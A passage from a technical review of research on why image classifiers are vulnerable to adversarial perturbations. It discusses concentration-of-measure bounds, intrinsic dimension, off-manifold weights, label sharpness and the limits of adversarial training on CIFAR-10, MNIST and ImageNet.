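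Networks do make more mistakes on ambiguous pictures. For the RobustBench models that Zhang and Evans examined, the average uncertainty of the misclassified images was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. They therefore repeated the search for slowly expanding regions, using unions of balls or cubes, but accepted only regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. With an error rate of about 5%, the limits on accuracy under attack were:

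| Change | Any region | Uncertain regions only |
|---|---|---|
| l∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| l∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| l∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| l2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| l2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| l2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

For the usual attack, the restriction lowers the limit on accuracy under attack by only 1.4 points. The effect is larger for less accurate classifiers. At 8% error and a perturbation size of 8/255, the limit falls from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time had about that error rate and was 66% accurate under attack, so the restriction removed a third of the gap between the network's accuracy and the limit.

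A better search could still raise the 82%, which comes from the best region this search found. Half spaces raised the earlier estimate, also 82%, in this way. Without the restriction, this search gave 92.4% at 8/255, below the 93.7% from half spaces. It also had only 5,000 images to choose from and 5,000 to test on, and few of them are ambiguous.

Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous inputs may explain the vulnerability of robustly trained networks better than concentration does. Their own experiment suggests that ambiguity makes a limited contribution. They let one robust network decline to classify the 2% of images with the highest label uncertainty, and its accuracy under attack on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The declined images account for only about 1.7 percentage points of the network's 40.5% error rate under attack. Since fewer than 20% of all images have an uncertainty above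 0.1, at least half of the errors must involve images whose labels people largely agree on. The experiment does not rule out that attacks succeed by pushing clear images towards ambiguous ones.

### Pairing images from different classes

Another method uses the labels from the start. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) considers two equally common classes and an attacker who can move images by up to ε. If a cat picture and a horse picture are less than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to their midpoint, so any classifier gets one of them wrong.

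The researchers looked for the largest possible set of such pairs, using each image at most once. If a share m of each class can be paired, every classifier is wrong on at least m/2 of the attacked images. They prove that some classifier achieves this bound. Unlike the error-region theorem, the bound also applies to classifiers that make no mistakes on unaltered images.

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 2,000 training images from each of two classes, cats and horses. Under l∞ changes, the lower bound on adversarial error was zero up to an ε of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. At the time, defences had worked only up to about 0.1. Under l2 changes, the bound rose earlier but stayed below the error of an adversarially trained network, and adversarial training failed entirely beyond an ε of 1.5.

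The bound of zero applies only to those 4,000 widely spaced images. A larger sample would contain closer pairs, so the bound is weaker evidence than it looks. Prescott and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a half space on one half of the data and measuring its growth on the other.

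## Why are trained networks fooled if images have so few dimensions?

On CIFAR-10, concentration of measure lowers the best possible classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point at the usual attack size, yet an ordinary network loses all of its accuracy. Low intrinsic dimension helps explain the difference. An attacker can change an image in any of the D directions in pixel space, but training images vary appreciably in only a few (d) of them, so they give a network almost no information about how to respond to changes in the other D − d.

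### A line of data in a plane

Suppose each input is a point in a plane, but all the data lie on the horizontal axis. Class A lies between 1 and 3, and class B between −3 and −1. A linear classifier computes x₁ + b·x₂ and outputs "A" if the result is positive. Since x₂ is zero for all the data, the classifier labels every data point correctly for any value of b.

The distance from a data point to the boundary does depend on b:

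|x₁| / √(1 + b²)

With b = 0, the boundary is vertical and the closest data points are 1 away from it. With b = 10, the boundary tilts so far that it almost lies along the data, and no data point is more than 0.3 from it. The shortest path from a data point across the boundary then runs almost straight up or down, away from the line of data. Training and test accuracy are 100% in both cases.

When there are many unseen directions, a small weight in each is enough to bring the classifier's boundary close to the data. A 26-dimensional class in CIFAR-10's pixel space leaves 3,046 unseen directions. If the classifier has a weight of 0.1 in each, the closest data points are 0.18 from the boundary in l2 distance. If each direction is a single pixel value, an l∞ change of 0.0033, less than one brightness step, crosses the boundary.

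Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin analysed tilted boundaries of this kind for linear classifiers in 2016. In 2021 Adi Shamir and colleagues reported that the boundaries of trained networks also stay close to the data surface, on artificial and real datasets.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, tested the effect of the unseen directions by varying only their number, D − d, which they call the codimension. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each, and placed the circles in spaces of increasing dimension by adding coordinates set to zero. A boundary midway between the circles withstands any l2 change smaller than 1 in any number of dimensions, but the trained networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew.

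They also measured the directions of the attacks and found that between 88% and 97% of the perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the perpendicular directions points straight at the other circle, and with a codimension of 500, almost any random direction is within 10 degrees of perpendicular. The fall in robustness is better evidence, since the data and the best possible rule had stayed the same.

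### Weights that training never touches

The example of the line doesn't explain why b should be large. One possible reason is that a network's weights start as random numbers. In 2019 Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that, with standard starting weights, a network's sensitivity to l∞ changes grows like √D, and found that the effect of image size persists after training.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that training can leave some of this starting randomness unchanged. The network has one layer of m hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the D input values and passes it on if it is positive. The output then adds or subtracts each unit's result according to a fixed sign. The training data lie exactly on a flat d-dimensional subspace.

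Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a unit's weights by adding multiples of the training inputs. Those inputs have no component off the subspace, so the changes have none either. The part of each unit's weights that points off the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. If k of the units are active for a given input, the slope of the output in the unseen directions is, with high probability, at least

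√( (k/2m) · (D − d)/D )

If half the units are active and d is much smaller than D, the output changes by at least 0.5 per unit of distance in the steepest unseen direction. In Melamed and colleagues' scaling, a CIFAR-10-sized input has a length of about 55, and the output is small for the training points that are least clearly classified. Moving one of these points by a small fraction of its length could therefore change its predicted label.

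A steep slope at one point does not guarantee a change of label, so the paper also proves that an adversarial perturbation exists. Its direction is the same for every input, and only its length varies. This theorem has much stricter conditions, requiring D − d to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²D), which allows at most eight hidden units when D = 3,072. The bound on the perturbation's length is also large, at about 45 times the network's output if a quarter of the units are active and push towards the wrong label. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of real attacks.

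Both results depend on dimension through the ratio (D − d)/D. For CIFAR-10 images, this ratio is 0.99 when d = 26 and still 0.90 when d = 300, so the large uncertainty about d hardly matters here.

The unseen weights keep their starting values, so reducing those values makes the weights less harmful. Melamed and colleagues prove that lowering the variance of the starting weights from 1/D to about 1/D² cuts the off-subspace slope to at most 1/√D. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, has the same effect if training lasts long enough. Melamed and colleagues also tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Attacks off the subspace and unrestricted attacks then needed larger changes to succeed, but attacks within the subspace were hardly affected.

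Images that haven't been projected onto a flat subspace don't lie exactly on one. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions hold 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% is spread over the others. Training therefore does change the weights in those other directions, though the signal there is weak.

### Clues in the unseen directions

Haldar and colleagues argue that leftover starting weights are not the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability. They consider training run to convergence. Under the usual loss functions, the weights of a network that fits its training data grow without limit, while their proportions approach those of a weighted sum of the training inputs. Leftover random weights that stay the same size become negligible by comparison. If the data lay exactly on a flat subspace, the vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues describe would therefore fade as training continued.

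In their model, the data form k clusters, each with one label. Each cluster is a d-dimensional patch in D-dimensional space, and a random shift moves the whole patch in all D directions, with standard deviation τ in each coordinate. The shifts are small, but they differ between clusters and so help predict the label, and a converged network gives them weight. An attacker can add a combination of the shifts that moves the network's output towards the other label, without changing the data in the d informative directions.

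Haldar and colleagues prove that the network labels new points from the clusters correctly, and that such an attack succeeds against it with high probability. If the two labels are about equally common and τ² is about d/D, the largest value their assumptions allow, the size of the attack is at most of the order of

- √(d/k) in l2 distance
- √(d/D) · √(2 log 2(D − d)) in l∞ distance

As D grows with d fixed, the l2 limit levels off and the l∞ limit tends to zero. The l∞ limit falls nearly sixfold as D increases from CIFAR-10's pixel count to ImageNet's, mainly because the same l2 change is spread over more values.

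How the data fill the added values determines whether an attack that shrinks in this way becomes less visible. The length of an input in this model stays roughly constant as D grows, so if the signal spreads evenly over all D values, each value gets fainter at the rate √(d/D), and the attack does not shrink relative to it. In simulations of this kind, the l∞ size of attacks that stayed on the manifold also fell towards zero. The result matters more when the extra values are the same in every image, as with a plain border.

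The theorem assumes that the centres of the clusters are nearly perpendicular to one another and that the spread within each cluster is small compared with √d. With the constants as printed, the conditions can't all hold unless d is in the millions, and no image dataset comes near the limit the theorem describes.

The two papers' experimental results also differ. When Haldar and colleagues started their simulated networks from weights a hundred times smaller, or added weight decay, robustness improved only slightly. The difference in the data can explain this. If the data lie on an exactly flat subspace, the only weights in the unseen directions are left over from initialization, and starting with small weights removes them. If the clusters are shifted in those directions, training itself creates the harmful weights. Photographs probably allow both mechanisms, but neither paper measures how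 much each contributes.

### Adding pixels without adding information

Haldar and colleagues tested the effect of the dimension gap on real images by surrounding MNIST digits with a grey border. A border three pixels wide raises D from 784 to 1,156 but leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. They trained a small convolutional network 30 times at each border width and attacked it.

Wider borders made the networks easier to fool. The l2 change needed to reduce accuracy to a low level shrank at first and then levelled off, as the theorem predicts. Accuracy under l∞ attacks also fell, including on Fashion-MNIST.

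Padding can't lower the best possible robustness, because a classifier can ignore the border and treat the rest of the image as before. So the increase in vulnerability comes entirely from the networks and their training, not from the data becoming impossible to classify robustly. The wider images also gave the network's first fully connected layer more weights, so the border was not the only change.

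The experiment on photographs used two ImageNet classes, dogs and churches, with the pictures scaled to three sizes. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained at each size. All the trained networks reached about 99% accuracy on unattacked images.

| Pixels per side | D | Local PCA | MLE | TwoNN | l2 length of an l∞ change of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 21 | 29 | 3.5 |
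| 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 22 | 30 | 7.0 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 23 | 31 | 17.4 |

As resolution rises, the ambient dimension D grows 25-fold, but estimates of the intrinsic dimension d barely change. Intrinsic dimension alone therefore can't explain why accuracy under l∞ attacks fell at higher resolutions.

Part of the fall comes from measuring changes in l∞ distance. The last column shows that a fixed l∞ change is five times as large in l2 distance at 320 pixels as at 64. A network that needed the same l2 change at every size would therefore look much less robust at high resolution. The direction of the trend also depended on the measure in the attacks by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

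The comparison at equal l∞ size is still informative, because high resolution doesn't have to make a classifier less robust to l∞ changes. As with the enlarged digits, a classifier could first shrink the larger pictures to 64 pixels by averaging, which never increases the largest change in any pixel, and then apply the 64-pixel classifier. It would be at least as robust as the 64-pixel classifier, but the networks trained at 320 pixels were less robust.

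### How much of pixel space does a network call a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues study how networks behave along the unseen directions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs, photographs or not, that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. They compare the dimension of this set with that of real photographs.

To draw a sample from the set, they start with an image whose pixel values are all random. They repeatedly adjust the image in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in the class, resetting any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and stop once the confidence passes 90%. For CIFAR-10, they estimate the dimension from up to a million samples per class.

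| Set of images | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of a CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, same class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| Real images of an ImageNet class | about 20 | – |
| Standard ImageNet network, same class | over 130,000 | – |

The same pattern appeared in CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. The set of images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 dimensions. The set for a meaningless string of letters had a similar ratio. Samples from both sets looked like noise.

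Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension brings the set close to every image, which would make adversarial examples easy to find. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random in pixel space. Let R be the root-mean-square length of its half-axes. The expected squared distance from a random point of the pixel cube to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

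The squared difference between each coordinate of the random point and that of the ellipsoid's centre averages 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, all of that difference counts towards the distance from the point to the ellipsoid, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the typical distance to the centre is √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance.

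In simulations with D = 3,072 and half-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7.1, which is still about four times the l2 length of the usual attack. The model therefore reproduces the trend but not the small distances at which real networks fail.

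The formula also shows that a region can have full dimension and still be small. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with R = 1 has an expected squared distance of about 470, almost as far as a low-dimensional one. The small cube with sides of 0.1 described earlier has a participation ratio of 3,072 but almost no volume. The ten classes also can't each fill most of pixel space, because a network can't assign 90% confidence to two classes at once.

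Comparing dimensions also can't distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so any image that it classifies with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small ball of similar images that also pass that threshold. The set of these images therefore has exactly 3,072 dimensions at a small enough scale, for any such network. The same is true of the images that a person would confidently call a cat, since a little added noise doesn't change the answer. The 20 dimensions of real cat photographs describe only the images that cameras produce, a much narrower set than the images people recognise as cats.

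The samples show how little a noise image has to change before a standard network becomes confident. A million images of pure noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the standard network. For ImageNet, pure noise would give about 130,800. The sampling process starts from noise and evidently hardly alters it. The high dimension and the short distance therefore both reflect how small a change the network needs.

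### The test on 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions of their hypothesis on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. More robust networks should have sets of lower dimension, and those sets should be farther from random points. Both predictions held. The average squared distance from a noise image to the set was close to zero for the most fragile networks and about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension. Distances from real images of other classes were slightly shorter but followed the same order. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

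In the most robust networks, the sets for a few classes had especially low dimension, and some samples from them were recognisable. For one network with 71% accuracy under attack, samples from sets with participation ratios of 80 to 140 included passable deer, dogs and horses. But another network with 43% accuracy under attack had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a network can become considerably more robust while its sets remain very high-dimensional by this measure.

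The correlation across networks does not show that lower dimension causes robustness, because robustness could instead lower the dimension. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes, so the sampling process has to alter the noise more to reach 90% confidence. Large alterations follow patterns that the network has learned, which lowers the dimension of the samples. Training networks to reduce the dimension would test the causal claim directly, but none of these networks was trained that way.

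Part of the greater distance may also reflect robust networks' lower confidence in general. They are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. A 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for a robust network and excludes most ordinary photographs of the class.

### Images that differ little but have different labels

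The unseen directions are not the only reason why networks differ in robustness. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compared networks trained on photographs and digits with networks trained on medical scans. A small tumour can change a scan's label while leaving nearly all of the image as it was. To capture this, they define the label sharpness of a two-class dataset as

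K = the largest value of |y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

over all pairs from a random sample of 1,000 images, where the labels y are 0 or 1. Pairs with the same label contribute nothing, so K is one divided by the shortest distance between two images with different labels.

They measured K for seven medical datasets and four others, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Typical values were 0.00025 for the medical datasets and 0.0001 for the others. The corresponding distances, 4,000 and 10,000, are possible only if brightness runs from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, they are about 16 and 39.

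Six networks were trained for each dataset on 500 to 1,750 images and attacked with l∞ changes of up to 8/255. The attacks increased a network's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, more when the dataset's labels were sharper. Networks for medical images were typically more vulnerable.

Label sharpness is usually higher for medical datasets than for natural ones, whereas both groups include datasets of lower and higher intrinsic dimension. Konz and Mazurowski also report that neither quantity depends on image resolution, so neither explains why dogs and churches became easier to confuse in larger pictures. Label sharpness is the better guide to differences between datasets, while the gap D − d is the better guide to the effect of adding pixels.

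The evidence for sharpness comes from only eleven datasets, and medical scans differ from photographs in many other respects. K also depends on a single pair of images, so one mislabelled picture could change it.

They support the finding with a theorem that the average distance to an adversarial example is at least of order 1/K for a large enough training set. This guarantee of robustness weakens as K rises, but it does not force networks with sharp labels to be fragile. An l∞ change of 2/255 moves an image of their size by at most 3.0 in l2 distance, so two images 16 apart would remain far apart even if the attack moved both towards each other.

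The proof also assumes that a trained network becomes as smooth as the true labels. Konz and Mazurowski define that smoothness only for images on the data surface and explicitly exclude adversarial images. The tilted boundary in the plane satisfies their definition because the labels along the line are the same for every b, but the classifier can still be arbitrarily steep off the line.

### What adversarial training changes

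These results identify errors that particular training methods leave behind, so they don't restore the claim that every classifier must be vulnerable. In each case, the data allow a robust rule that standard training did not find. A classifier in the plane can use the vertical boundary, one for padded digits can ignore the border, and one for the concentric circles can put its boundary midway between them.

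Adversarial training supplies some of the missing information, because the attacked images keep their original labels. In the plane, suppose the training points move by up to 0.5 in any direction. The classifier then has to keep its boundary at least 0.5 from the data, which requires b to be at most 1.73. The ordinary data had put no limit on b. Haldar and colleagues describe the altered images as a new dataset with all D dimensions, so that no unseen directions remain. They add that learning such a dataset takes many more examples.

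Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate how much of the necessary region the examples can cover. To be robust, a classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the data surface, a region they call a tube. Adversarial training samples only the balls of radius ε around the training images. Almost all of a high-dimensional tube lies near its outer edge, and a point there is inside an image's ball only if it is almost directly above the image. For a fixed number n of training images on a d-dimensional surface, the covered share of the tube is at most about

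n · (2π/(D − d))^(d/2) · ε^d / (volume of the surface)

For example, random points on a flat 26-dimensional sheet with sides of 9.6 are about 20 apart, like CIFAR-10 images. Balls of radius 1.74 around 50,000 such points cover about 10^−18 of the sheet and less than 10^−49 of the tube. The first fraction is small because there are too few images, and the unseen directions reduce coverage by a further factor of about 10^32.

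The surface's own dimension, d, determines how many training images would be enough. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare adversarial training with a rule that copies the label of the nearest training image. Suppose the classes are 2r apart and the classifier must withstand perturbations of size ε. If adversarial training guarantees correct labels only within r of each training image, every point of the surface has to lie within r − ε of a training image. For the nearest-neighbour rule, a distance of 2(r − ε) is enough. For two parallel flat sheets, the nearest-neighbour rule therefore needs fewer images by a factor of at least 2^(d/2), which is 8,192 at d = 26.

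Experiments confirmed this difference between the nearest-neighbour rule and adversarial training on two flat squares in parallel planes, 2 apart, in spaces of increasing dimension. With 450 training points, the nearest-neighbour rule withstood every attack smaller than 1. A network adversarially trained on the same points was still fooled by some attacks smaller than 1, and these became easier to find as the codimension grew. Even with 6,498 training points, adversarial training did not match the nearest-neighbour rule's robustness.

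CIFAR-10 does not meet the condition for the nearest-neighbour guarantee. Neighbouring images are about 12 apart, so with an ε of 1.74 the classes would need to be more than 15 apart. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour rule withstood attacks designed for networks, keeping 78% accuracy on images that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to zero. An attack designed for the rule itself did fool it, though some of the altered digits also began to look like the wrong digit to people.

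Real networks do much better than the coverage calculation implies, because it assumes the worst case everywhere outside the balls. The best RobustBench model correctly classifies 75% of attacked test images, although almost none of them lie near a ball around a training image. It must therefore have learned something about the unseen directions that carries over from one image to another.

A network's vulnerability also depends on the norm used in training. For two concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the boundary that best resists l∞ changes comes much closer to the inner sphere in l2 distance as the dimension D grows. With radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the best l2 boundary is 0.15 from both spheres everywhere, while the best l∞ boundary comes within about 0.033 of the inner sphere in places. A network trained against l∞ attacks can therefore learn the best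 l∞ boundary and still be vulnerable to small l2 changes.
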